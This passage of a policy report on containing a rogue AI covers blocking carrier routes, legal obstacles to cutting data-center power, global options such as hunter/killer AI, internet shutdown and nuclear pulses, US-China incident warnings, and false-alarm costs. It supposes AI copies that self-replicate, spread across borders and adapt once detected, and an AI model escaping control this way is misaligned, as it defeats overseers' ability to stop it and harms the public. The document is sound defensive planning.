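Other carriers need to know that a route withdrawal is deliberate. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), notes that monitoring systems would detect a very large change in routes and probably trigger automatic rollback or filtering. An operator in another country could mistake a lawful containment order for an attack, and its equipment might counteract the order. The paper also mentions a major outage in 2020, when a network unintentionally failed to honor its neighbors' withdrawals. The carrier therefore has to check from outside its own network that a block has taken effect, and check again after lifting it.

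Getting every relevant company to act is harder. Colgan and colleagues say that blocking every network path to a site means reaching many private parties, and that the available legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both. For example, a data center might have six links to outside networks, each belonging to a different company. If officials have a 95% chance of getting any one company to act on the first night, and these chances are independent, they have only a 74% chance of closing all six links. If agreements made beforehand raise each company's chance to 99%, the overall chance rises to 94%. Officials may do better to approach the building's operator, who can disconnect the cables where they enter the customer's equipment.

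The instruction to a carrier's night shift could be fairly short:

> On an authenticated order from the national duty officer, discard all traffic to and from the listed addresses within 30 minutes. Do not block any address on the protected list. Confirm from an outside connection that the block works, and report the time to the duty officer. Remove the block after 72 hours unless a renewal arrives.

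Officials need a way to prove that the order is genuine, such as a digital signature that the carrier has recently tested, since a forged order could easily knock a company offline. The protected list would include hospitals, emergency call centers and the officials' own communications. Somebody has to maintain the list and decide what happens when a rogue copy is running on a protected hospital's server. The carrier might then refer the address back to the duty officer, who could ask the hospital to isolate the machine.

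### Why US officials can't count on cutting the power

No computer runs without electricity, but when Colgan and colleagues examined whether American authorities could cut it off, they concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". They examined only US domestic authority, so officials elsewhere would need to check their own laws.

A power cut would be most wanted in a middle-range case like the colocation example, where a moderately dangerous system runs on machines that people can identify, but nobody can shut down the software. Officials would still worry about acting lawfully, and the utility would worry about being sued. The paper does not base its case on an existential emergency, in which governments might quickly disregard legal obstacles.

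American electricity law offers little help in disconnecting a rogue AI. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explained that the rules for the grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility, or for a program in one building that endangers people thousands of miles away. Utilities do cut off customers in an emergency, but to protect the grid, and in this case nothing would be wrong with the grid. If private companies refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues expect the realistic option to be going to court. Heatmap News noted that this could take long enough for the system to copy itself elsewhere.

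Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the federal government an emergency power over electricity. It refers to temporary connections and to generating, delivering and transmitting power, and officials have recently used it to keep power plants running. In May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered a Michigan utility not to retire its J.H. Campbell plant as planned, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review. An energy secretary who invoked the section to cut off a customer would be asking a court to accept nearly the opposite use.

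The courts may reject such orders. *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Michigan Coal-Fired Plant Operating* (Proctor, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the Campbell order in September 2026, and that the decision could affect similar orders for other plants. The ruling came about 16 months after the first order. Review that slow would not help a company wrongly cut off from power, but the prospect of eventually losing in court might still discourage an official from issuing a justified order.

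Even a lawful order to cut power might not stop the machines, because data centers have batteries that take over when the grid connection fails, and generators usually follow. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. A utility can disconnect its own line, but it doesn't control equipment on the customer's side of the meter. Officials would therefore need the operator's cooperation, or a court order against the operator, to make the power cut work. With either, they could have the operator shut down the machines directly.

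Disconnecting a very large data center could also endanger other electricity users. The supply of power on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment, and a sudden fall in demand upsets the balance. In 2026, data centers dropped 3 gigawatts of demand, about the output of three large nuclear reactors, within seconds from PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*).

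Regulators have become alarmed about this kind of event. *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the nonprofit responsible for grid reliability, warned of cascading outages if the largest data centers remain unregulated. NERC followed up in May 2026 with a "level three" warning to the industry about data centers, which *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) compares to a blaring siren.

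Savalia expects mandatory rules soon that would make data centers stay connected through brief disturbances, while AI safety planners want a faster way to disconnect them. The two aims are compatible if the playbook lets the grid operator schedule the cut, so that power plants can reduce their output at the same rate. The cut might take minutes instead of seconds, but it would avoid disrupting the surrounding region. The risk of disruption is also much smaller in the middle-range case, since one firm's leased machines use far less electricity than a giant AI campus.

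Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The criticism fits the AI Kill Switch Act, which names a secretary to give the order but addresses it to the developer. They propose no remedy, but their findings suggest that legislators who want a workable way to cut power should let officials issue a fast, reviewable order to the data center operator, who can turn off both the machines and the generators. The utility would be a backup if the operator refused.

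### Options with global reach

Everything on the ladder assumes that officials know roughly where the system is running. Vermeer considered three options for a rogue AI that had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He chose only options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. Under Gruetzemacher's severity classes, these would go beyond even the widest infrastructure shutdowns. Vermeer left out local measures such as segmenting networks or cutting power to a data center, although he thinks they would probably be critical to any overall strategy.

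Specialized AI would be the most targeted of the three. Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would search for and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both would have to be skilled at breaking into computers and able to compete with an opponent that adapts.

The hunter/killer would also have to remain under human control, and Vermeer doubts that a fully controllable system could defeat an opponent with no such restraints. But the hunter/killer might have whole data centers available while the rogue AI scavenged for hardware. He considers specialized AI more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative.

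Since he wrote in November 2025, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has made the hacking requirement look easier to meet and human control look harder.

The legal difficulty is at least as great. Either kind of program would enter computers, many of them in other countries, without their owners' consent. The acting state would have to plead necessity for each intrusion or get permission from every government concerned. Digital vermin would also slow down or disable the machines they occupied, including those in hospitals. Vermeer considers a built-in off switch desirable but optional, because the rogue AI might exploit it. Playbook drafters should rule out releasing digital vermin without one, since that would create a second containment problem.

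The broadest network measure is a global internet shutdown, which would aim to keep copies of a rogue AI from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer examined three ways to attempt it:

- **Withdrawing routes.** If all the largest carriers withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. But many of these carriers are outside the United States, and the plan assumes that Washington could direct almost all of them simultaneously.
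- **Disabling the domain name system.** This is the directory that turns names such as a website's address into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, which sit at the top of the directory. Nine have headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Because other servers keep copies of the directory, most lookups would fail only after about a day.
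- **Disconnecting cables.** Networks meet at more than 1,500 internet exchange points, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables connect the continents. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to take part.

Vermeer judges the first two extremely difficult but perhaps feasible for a limited time, and he thinks the domain name system is the easier of the two. He considers physical disconnection probably infeasible. The first two also depend on a rogue AI needing the same routing and naming services as ordinary users, and he thinks a very capable system might not need them.

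An internet shutdown would do great harm even if it failed to stop the AI. Financial systems, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of power and water plants all depend on the internet, and the damage would grow each day. A successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, so people would have to find and delete the remaining copies without using the internet. Truby's proposal for authenticated radio broadcasts would help governments reach the public during a shutdown, but engineers in different countries would need their own way to exchange technical information.

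The third option is to explode nuclear weapons in space above the target, creating a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The pulse causes voltage surges in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer finds that this option would make sense only if four assumptions held: the pulse would damage enough of the equipment the AI relied on, the United States would have enough suitable weapons, the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to respond, and other nuclear powers would not retaliate.

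He doubts that all four could hold at once, and each has problems. A building with metal siding and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and nobody can learn how well real data centers would withstand it unless someone sets off a weapon. He roughly estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The pulse could cripple the electricity supply that hospitals and water systems need. Without credible warning, the explosions would look identical to a first strike to any nuclear-armed state.

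Vermeer also points out that if officials knew where the important machines were, they would have better options than a pulse, such as cutting power to a group of data centers. Without that knowledge, they would need so many explosions that the harm to people would be hard to distinguish from the catastrophe they were trying to prevent. He concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and there is no good reason to list it in an international playbook.

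Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, with specialized AI first, then an internet shutdown to prevent further spread, and the pulse only as a last resort. He admits that even this might not be enough. The order matters because a shutdown that cut off the copies of the rogue AI from each other would also cut off the programs hunting them from the people supervising those programs.

He concludes that, because a single state is unlikely to succeed with a fast action of global reach, authorities would have to rely on local, national and regional measures that they coordinate with partners. They can do that quickly only if they have planned it before the crisis. For the drafters of a playbook, this means putting most of their effort into the lower rungs of the ladder, where a cloud engineer in Ireland and another in Brazil can each suspend the right accounts within an hour if both already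 know which file to look for.

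## Warning other governments and acting together

An engineer in Brazil will know which file to look for only if someone in Ireland or Canada sends a warning detailed enough to act on. A message like "We have a serious AI incident" might alert a minister, but it would not help a night shift search a data center.

### What a usable warning contains

A usable warning covers what the sender saw, where it saw it, how sure it is, what it is already doing, and what it asks of the receiver. The table gives these five points for the Irish example, in which a provider found unauthorized copies of a Canadian laboratory's model on forty accounts.

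| Point | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender saw | "A rogue AI is spreading" | Forty accounts, opened with one stolen card, ran copies of one model; file fingerprint attached |
| Where | "Several countries" | One cloud region in Ireland, from 21:40 UTC on Saturday; the copies contacted the listed addresses in Brazil and Japan |
| How sure | "High confidence" | The laboratory confirmed the match; nobody outside it has checked |
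| What the sender is doing | "We are responding" | The provider suspended the accounts at 23:10 UTC and kept an image of each machine |
| What it asks | "Please be vigilant" | Search for the fingerprint, suspend matching accounts, reply within two hours |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. A laboratory can share it without revealing how its model works, which removes one reason to hesitate. But changing a single number in the file produces a different code, so a compressed or retrained copy would not match. The sender should add other signs, such as the addresses the copies contact.

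The sender's confidence is the hardest part of a warning to pass on, because each government has different things at stake and so its own threshold for acting. Suppose Japanese officials think there is a 10% chance that a rogue AI is present, or odds of 1 to 9. They then receive a warning that is four times as likely to arrive if a rogue AI is present as if none is. The odds rise to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A second, independent warning of the same quality would raise them to 16 to 9, or 64%. With the invented figures used earlier, that would pass the 50% threshold for cutting connections in several countries.

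But if Ireland and Canada both rely on the same laboratory's match, the second warning adds no evidence and the right figure is still 31%. Each warning should name its underlying source and any earlier warning it repeats, so that one mistake forwarded by several governments doesn't look like widespread agreement.

### How a warning differs from a hotline call

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis (War on the Rocks, 2026). Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculations. These calls have no fixed content and are mainly meant to stop the other side from misreading events. A government sending a containment warning would instead use a fixed form, address it to a duty officer, and request specific work.

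AI creates a need for governments to warn each other and act together. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has also published a warning that governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

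Reassuring the victim is difficult because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. A government's claim would be more believable if it handed over the agents' addresses and credentials, which would also help the victim shut them out. A containment warning is easier to trust because the receiver can search for the file.

The two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987 are a better model than the leaders' hotline, because a standing office can receive a technical notice without involving a president. According to War on the Rocks, the governments put the centers in the US State Department and the Soviet defense ministry, and in 2013 extended their role to crises involving information technology.

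### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have made some progress toward an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), but Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start one during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

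US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. US officials at the meeting proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, the notices could cover rogue AI detected anywhere in the world, as well as actions by a country's own autonomous systems that the other side might mistake for an attack. It was unclear at that point how keen Beijing was on the proposal.

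The White House announced the channel on 25 September and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both texts:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
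| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported. The difference is probably political, but the term could matter in an operating manual. An official who read "SI" literally could decide that the manual did not cover a modest model copying itself between household devices.

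Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in comments to AFP whether an incident meant "a stolen model", "an AI-enabled intrusion" or "a market crash", and who would sit at each end.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no start date and did not say how officials would handle alerts.

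In EconoTimes' account, the channel would carry notices about incidents involving each country's own models. That is narrower than the September proposal, which covered rogue AI anywhere. A provider that finds an unfamiliar model on its machines does not know whose it is, so a channel limited to each side's own models would not cover its report. Bessent may not have meant to define the channel's scope, but the operating rules would have to.

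### What the November meetings settled

Officials were expected to work out the details around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he had given no details of their contents or when the two sides would negotiate them.

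By 21 November, neither government had published triggers, operators or response times for the channel. It was also unclear whether the dialogue had held its November session. The two sides may have settled some of this privately, but cloud providers and other governments can't plan around rules they haven't seen.

Diplomats and finance officials can negotiate a channel, but the people answering it must be able to recognize a matching model file at any hour. Bessent runs the U.S. Treasury, and the North American department of China's foreign ministry led the previous AI dialogue, with the technology and internet regulators in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The rules should name offices instead of people, since officials change. Trump replaced the White House's cyber director that same autumn, after a series of technology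 outages.

The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) listed separately from the AI channel. If an AI agent broke into a military network, officers might use one line while civilian officials used the other, and their accounts could differ. The offices receiving these messages would need to share them with each other.

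### Confidence-building without verification

A War on the Rocks article classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The channel has no verification or enforcement mechanism and does not restrain AI development in either country. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Negotiating them can also become an end in itself. Even so, the article argues that well-defined lines of communication between rivals are often better than none, especially in a crisis.

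The lack of verification matters less for containment than in an arms treaty, because a government that receives a warning can check it against its own machines. But if Beijing sent no warnings for a year, Washington could not tell whether Chinese laboratories had had no incidents or officials had concealed them. Beijing would have the same problem with Washington.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for Washington and Beijing to form a "habit of talking" before a crisis comes. It notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Regular contact would help with the silence problem, because two offices that exchange minor notices every month would each see when the other stopped. It would also show officials roughly how often the other side's alarms turn out to be false.

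Politics could still interrupt the habit. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. A speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said the two governments' talks on AI rest on "mutual interest" and not on trust. Both governments benefit from hearing about an escaped model, so they have a good reason to keep this line open during a trade dispute. But a government that expected to gain from withholding warnings might do so.

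### What companies tell their governments

A government can warn others only about what it knows, and much of that comes from the companies that lose control of their models. California's rule on escaped weights applies only if someone is killed or injured. A developer that lost a model but knew of no such harm might not have to report the loss under that rule, and American officials would then have nothing to pass on unless the company told them voluntarily.

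Reporting deadlines allow further delay. If a rule like New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the July incident from the day the company noticed suspicious activity, OpenAI's report could have reached officials as late as 22 July, nine days after the intrusion ended. Any check by those officials would have taken more time.

Chinese companies have their own reasons to stay silent. In AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Brookings fellow Kyle Chan said that Chinese laboratories were "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October, a group of investigators with roots in California reported that agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent were seeking information from a map app. Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

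Outsiders may notice an incident before the responsible government does. A channel should let officials ask "Is this yours?" as well as send warnings, and governments should have to answer by a set deadline.

Confidentiality also limits what governments can share. A company's report might describe its model's design or an unpatched software flaw, and giving that to a rival government could cause a second incident. Legislators could require reports in two parts. The first would contain only the file's fingerprint, the addresses involved and the times, and officials could send it abroad at once. The second would stay in the country unless the company agreed to its release or a senior official approved it.

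### From notification to joint action

A duty to notify only requires a government to send a warning on time. The government that receives the warning can ignore it without breaking any promise. The US-China channel, as announced, goes no further than a duty to notify. Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but an agreement to suspend matching accounts would require much less of either government.

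Governments acting together would have to agree on timing. Suppose 100 copies of a rogue AI run in equal numbers in four countries and double every three hours. Three governments can act immediately, but the fourth needs twelve hours. If all four wait, they will face 1,600 copies. If the first three remove their copies immediately, the 25 in the fourth country will grow to 400 before its government can act. Acting early leaves fewer copies to find, provided the three governments can keep the remaining copies from spreading back into their countries.

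If they can't, some of the 400 will have crossed the border and the three will have to start again. An adversarial system might also infer from the first suspended accounts that it had been found, and change its behavior. A playbook could let each state suspend accounts as soon as its own evidence allows, and reserve a common start time for systems that move between countries to avoid countermeasures. The states would need to set that time in UTC and decide beforehand how long to wait for a government that had not replied.

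Governments would also need to recognize one another's orders. A Canadian order has no legal force over a company in Brazil. Under the bill for the proposed American kill switch, the US homeland security secretary must determine for himself that an incident has occurred, so a finding by the Irish or Chinese government would not be enough.

The European arrest warrant is a partial model. A court in one EU country carries out an arrest order from another and can refuse only on listed grounds. EU members can do this because they share treaties and a common court. The United States and China have no comparable treaties or court, so recognition of each other's orders would probably have to start very small.

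When a foreign order is to suspend accounts that match a fingerprint, the local duty officer could check the signature and the match. The order would then take effect as a domestic one unless the officer objected within an hour. Each government would decide for itself on national segmentation. The states would also need a rule on who pays for mistakes. If a Canadian laboratory's wrong match shut down a Brazilian company, it would be reasonable for Canada to compensate the company, which would also give Canadian officials a reason to check before they sign.

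A hotline between Washington and Beijing would help Ireland, Brazil or Japan only if one of the two governments passed the warning on. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, and the scientists who met in Venice in 2024 wanted a network of national authorities. Either arrangement could spread warnings more widely. Governments should be able to join the warning network without promising to act, because sharing only fingerprints and addresses has little downside and excluded countries wouldn't know which files to search for.

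Some states would accept the warnings but decline everything else, and a rogue AI could keep running there. Other states could offer technical help or ask the company that owns the machines it runs on to act voluntarily. If both failed, their remaining peaceful option would be to block internet traffic from that country at their own borders, which would also cut off people whose government had never agreed to the plan.

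## Planning for false alarms

Governments that block another country's internet traffic hurt the people there whether or not a rogue AI is running. Governments following a playbook will sometimes take such measures by mistake, so its drafters have to decide beforehand how many mistakes they can accept and who will pay for the damage.

### Three ways to be wrong

A monitoring tool can produce a pattern that looks like an incident and lead officials to act when nothing has happened. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) describes one such pattern. Iran's second shutdown of the year began on 1 March, and the government announced restoration on 26 May. Weeks before the announcement, the number of Iranian machines visible to the scanning company Censys rose about sevenfold, although the country was no easier to reach. An official who used a count like this to judge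 a containment block could conclude that the block had failed and order a wider one.

Officials may also be right that something is wrong but mistake the cause. A criminal gang running a stolen model on rented machines could look like software copying itself, and so could a faulty update that makes thousands of computers contact unfamiliar addresses. Establishing who or what is behind an attack, which security specialists call attribution, often takes longer than an emergency allows. When the ship Eagle S lost its anchor in the Baltic Sea and damaged undersea cables, many people suspected sabotage. The Brussels think tank EIAS (2026) reports that the cause was a technical fault, and that Finnish intelligence has since questioned the usual explanation for several other Baltic cases.

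Mistaking the cause of an incident matters more as the response grows. Suspending forty fraudulent accounts works equally well against a criminal gang or a rogue AI. But segmenting a country's networks because of a faulty update would do great damage, when an engineer could have reversed the update.

The third error is responding too broadly to a real incident. In September 2021, after several cheating scandals, the Indian state of Rajasthan wanted to prevent cheating in a teachers' exam. District governments had mobile internet switched off from 6 am to 6 pm, and the shutdown reached an estimated 25 million people (Gunsilius and Van Dijcke, 2023, *Free Discontinuity Regression*). Some districts cut service without notice. The officials were right about the threat, so better evidence of cheating would not have prevented this error, but a limit on the size of the response might have.

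### Why most alarms would be false

Real rogue AI emergencies are probably rare among the events that resemble them, so most of the alarms raised by even a good test would be false. In an invented example, duty officers in the states that signed a playbook receive 10,000 serious alerts a year, of which 2 are real rogue AI incidents. Their test catches 95% of real incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the other alerts. It would flag about 102 alerts a year, and about 100 of them would be false alarms.

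Of 10,000 alerts, 2 are real incidents, and the test flags 1.9 of them on average. It also flags 1% of the other 9,998, or about 100. A flag is therefore right about 1.9 times in 102, or 2% of the time. The officer needs this figure, which depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all alerts that are real. Many people would guess 95%, which is the chance that a real incident produces a flag.

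Suppose the officers then apply a second, equally accurate test to only the flagged alerts. If its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it clears 99 of the 100 false flags and keeps 1.8 of the 1.9 real ones. Both tests flag about 2.8 alerts a year, and 64% of them are real.

The second test adds nothing if it uses the same data as the first, just as a second government's warning adds nothing if both governments rely on the same laboratory. Even partial overlap makes the second test much less useful. Suppose a fifth of 100 false flags come from errors in a source that both tests use. About 20 false flags then remain after the second test, along with one of the other 80.

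| Evidence | Real incidents flagged per year | False flags per year | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.9 | 100 | 2% |
| Two independent tests | 1.8 | 1 | 64% |
| Two tests, with a fifth of false flags from a shared source | 1.8 | 21 | 8% |
| Two tests that read exactly the same data | 1.9 | 100 | 2% |

Officials who believed the probability was 64% when it was really 8% could cut connections in several countries when, under the invented costs used earlier, the evidence was too weak to justify segmenting even one country's networks.

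Nobody knows how many of the alerts would be real. If 20 in 10,000 were real instead of 2, a single flag would be right about 16% of the time. But once a laboratory has confirmed an escape, perhaps one in ten new alerts that mention the same model file would be real, and a single flag on one of those would be right 91% of the time. A playbook could therefore require two tests for the first alert and only one for later alerts linked to a confirmed incident.

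A false alarm here means only that no rogue AI is present. Many of the 9,998 alerts could come from break-ins by human criminals, so officers who rule out a rogue AI should pass the alert to the police or a cybersecurity agency instead of closing it.

### What a day without the internet costs

Officials can't decide how much evidence to require before a shutdown without knowing what it would cost, and the published estimates differ enormously. *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016), a Brookings Institution study, was one of the earliest attempts to compare countries. West multiplied a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by the fraction of the year the shutdown lasted and by the internet's share of the economy. He then added $1.54 of losses elsewhere for each dollar lost directly. By this method, a week-long outage in the United States would cause about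 $21 billion in direct losses and at least $54.1 billion in total.

The weak point is the 1.54 multiplier, which comes from a 2009 estimate of how many other jobs each internet job supports. West considered his totals conservative because he left out lost taxes, lower worker productivity and damage to investors' confidence.

*The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), a Deloitte report commissioned by Facebook, estimated that an internet shutdown costs a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, and a poorly connected one $0.6 million. The estimates draw on academic research into how internet access affects growth. Deloitte warned that they might be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, because that research covers longer periods.

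The monitoring group NetBlocks still uses West's formula in its COST calculator, together with a similar African framework, and journalists often quote the results. Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) gives Iran's loss as $37.4 million a day, citing Top10VPN's head of research. Fox News' *Iran has repeatedly proved itself ‘untrustworthy’ in negotiations* reports that he used COST. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* attributes a figure of more than $37 million to NetBlocks. Readers could mistake these figures for separate estimates, though they come from one calculator, which is the same problem as two tests that share a source.

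The Internet Society (2025), a nonprofit that promotes internet access, tried to separate the economic effect of an internet shutdown from the effect of the unrest that often surrounds it. Its NetLoss calculator uses one model to predict shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, and a second to estimate how the predicted shutdowns affect GDP, unemployment and foreign investment. The method assumes that elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy only by making new shutdowns more likely, which is doubtful, since an election can worry investors by itself.

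In the Internet Society's example, a ten-day total shutdown of India in 2021 costs $83 million, or about 0.03% of GDP on each day. The figure is so low partly because the formula multiplies the loss by 35%, the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional. With a share of 100%, the same ten days would have cost $237 million. There seems to be no economic reason for a blackout to cost less in a year when officials also blocked many individual apps.

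Gunsilius and Van Dijcke used phone location data to measure activity during the exam-day blackout in Rajasthan. Many phones kept recording their position by satellite and sent the data later. The researchers counted how often phones appeared within 150 meters of about 108,000 shops and other businesses, and compared the day with the three previous Sundays. Activity fell by about 35% in the east of the state. They reduced this to 25% because movement is an imperfect measure of output, and found no sign of recovery the next day. The study is limited because it covers one day in one state, people near a shop may buy nothing, and some may have made their purchases later in the week.

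Estimates of what a day offline costs Pakistan depend heavily on the method. Al Jazeera's *24 ساعة بلا إنترنت.. كيف يشل انقطاع الشبكة اقتصاد الدول؟* reports that the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics (PIDE) put the cost at $4.5 million, while COST gives $53.2 million. The next table converts the estimates into shares of a normal day's output in the affected place.

| Estimate | Case | Share of a day's output lost |
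|---|---|---|
| Internet Society | India, total shutdown | 0.03% |
| PIDE | Pakistan | 0.6% |
| Deloitte | Three example countries | 0.4% to 1.9% |
| NetBlocks (COST) | Pakistan | About 7% |
| West | United States, one week | About 15% |
| Gunsilius and Van Dijcke | Rajasthan, one day | About 25% |

The highest figure in the table is more than 800 times the lowest. A government that chose the lowest figure could justify a national shutdown on almost any suspicion. Drafters should work from the high end, particularly since the highest figure is the only one based on an actual shutdown.

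Even the high estimates may be too low for a cut across several countries. Economists have begun to study accidental breaks in undersea cables, which are useful because no government chose their timing. Cariolle (2026), in *Digital Disasters*, found that night-time light, a rough measure of economic activity, fell by 12% over the fifteen months after a cable break along the West African coast, though capitals recovered quickly. Smaller cities did not. Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache (2026), in *Digital Chokepoints*, are modeling how traffic is rerouted after a cable fails and what the delays cost. A containment order would deliberately close those other routes, so it would probably cause larger losses than a cable accident.

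### Harms the estimates leave out

GDP barely reflects some of the harm a communications shutdown causes, such as a patient being unable to call an ambulance. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, on Schneier on Security, reports that when Afghanistan's government switched off the internet for two days in September 2025, communities still recovering from an earthquake lost emergency communications, flights stopped and banking was interrupted. West reports that Pakistan disrupted a major hospital and an airport in 2015 when it cut mobile service within five kilometers of a parade.

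Payments are only partly included. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke note that cash machines ran out during similar shutdowns in India, because people who normally pay by phone all needed cash at once. According to the University of Melbourne article, Iran's blocks on encrypted connections have also disrupted company payment systems and employees' login codes. Login failures could slow containment, since cloud engineers use the same kind of codes to reach the machines they have to isolate.

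National totals also don't show who bears the loss. An official of Iran's chamber of commerce said 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin and only about 3% of the country's digital workers had insurance (IntelliNews, *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*).

### What false alarms cost later

False alarms can also weaken the response to later alarms. In the invented example, a single flag is right 2% of the time, which would narrowly justify isolating a cloud region at the costs assumed earlier. But officials who followed that rule would isolate a region about twice a week, almost always needlessly. After a few months, duty officers would probably stop hurrying and foreign governments would probably ignore the warnings. The calculation misses this effect because it treats each alarm separately.

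Companies may also resist the next order after a false alarm. A carrier that cut off a hospital unnecessarily would face angry customers even if a statute protected it from lawsuits, and its lawyers would want more proof next time. Operators already have reasons to be skeptical of shutdown orders. In a September 2026 report, the telecoms company Vodafone argued that government shutdowns impose growing costs and often fail to achieve their aims. It cited a count of at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025.

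If neighbors cut off a state by mistake, it might block their traffic in return, stop sharing warnings, or treat the cut as the start of an attack. An apology might not be enough, because the economic loss can continue after the block ends and the neighbors may have profited from it. Cariolle found that nearby economies with working cables gained 0.5% to about 1% of GDP after a cable break. The states that order the block should therefore tell the affected government what they are blocking, why, and when the block will end. A prepared notice would take a few minutes to send, though a government might reasonably delay it if the rogue AI could be reading the recipient's messages.

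### Safeguards and the time they take

**Reversible first steps.** Officials can start with measures they can undo within an hour, such as suspending matching accounts or refusing requests for new machines in one region. Starting small delays containment only if the threat is real and the first step fails. If copies double every three hours, as in the earlier example, a failed six-hour trial leaves four times as many to find.

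Slowing internet traffic is another mild option. Deloitte estimated that halving connection speeds costs an average of 0.15% of daily GDP, far less than a full shutdown in a well-connected country. Halving speeds would roughly double the time a rogue AI needs to copy a large model file, but would do little to stop copies from exchanging short commands.

Circuit breakers need special care because they can cause false alarms themselves. Gruetzemacher wants them to disconnect by default if someone tampers with them. This is sensible against an adversary, which would otherwise disable the breaker first. But a broken sensor could then cut a connection when nothing is wrong, so the rule suits a laboratory's test network better than a hospital's only link.

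An automatic expiry, such as the 72-hour limit in the Irish example, doesn't slow the first action, but it sets a deadline. If officials fail to renew a justified block by then, the AI's copies can reconnect, so the people gathering evidence for renewal have to start work as soon as the block begins.

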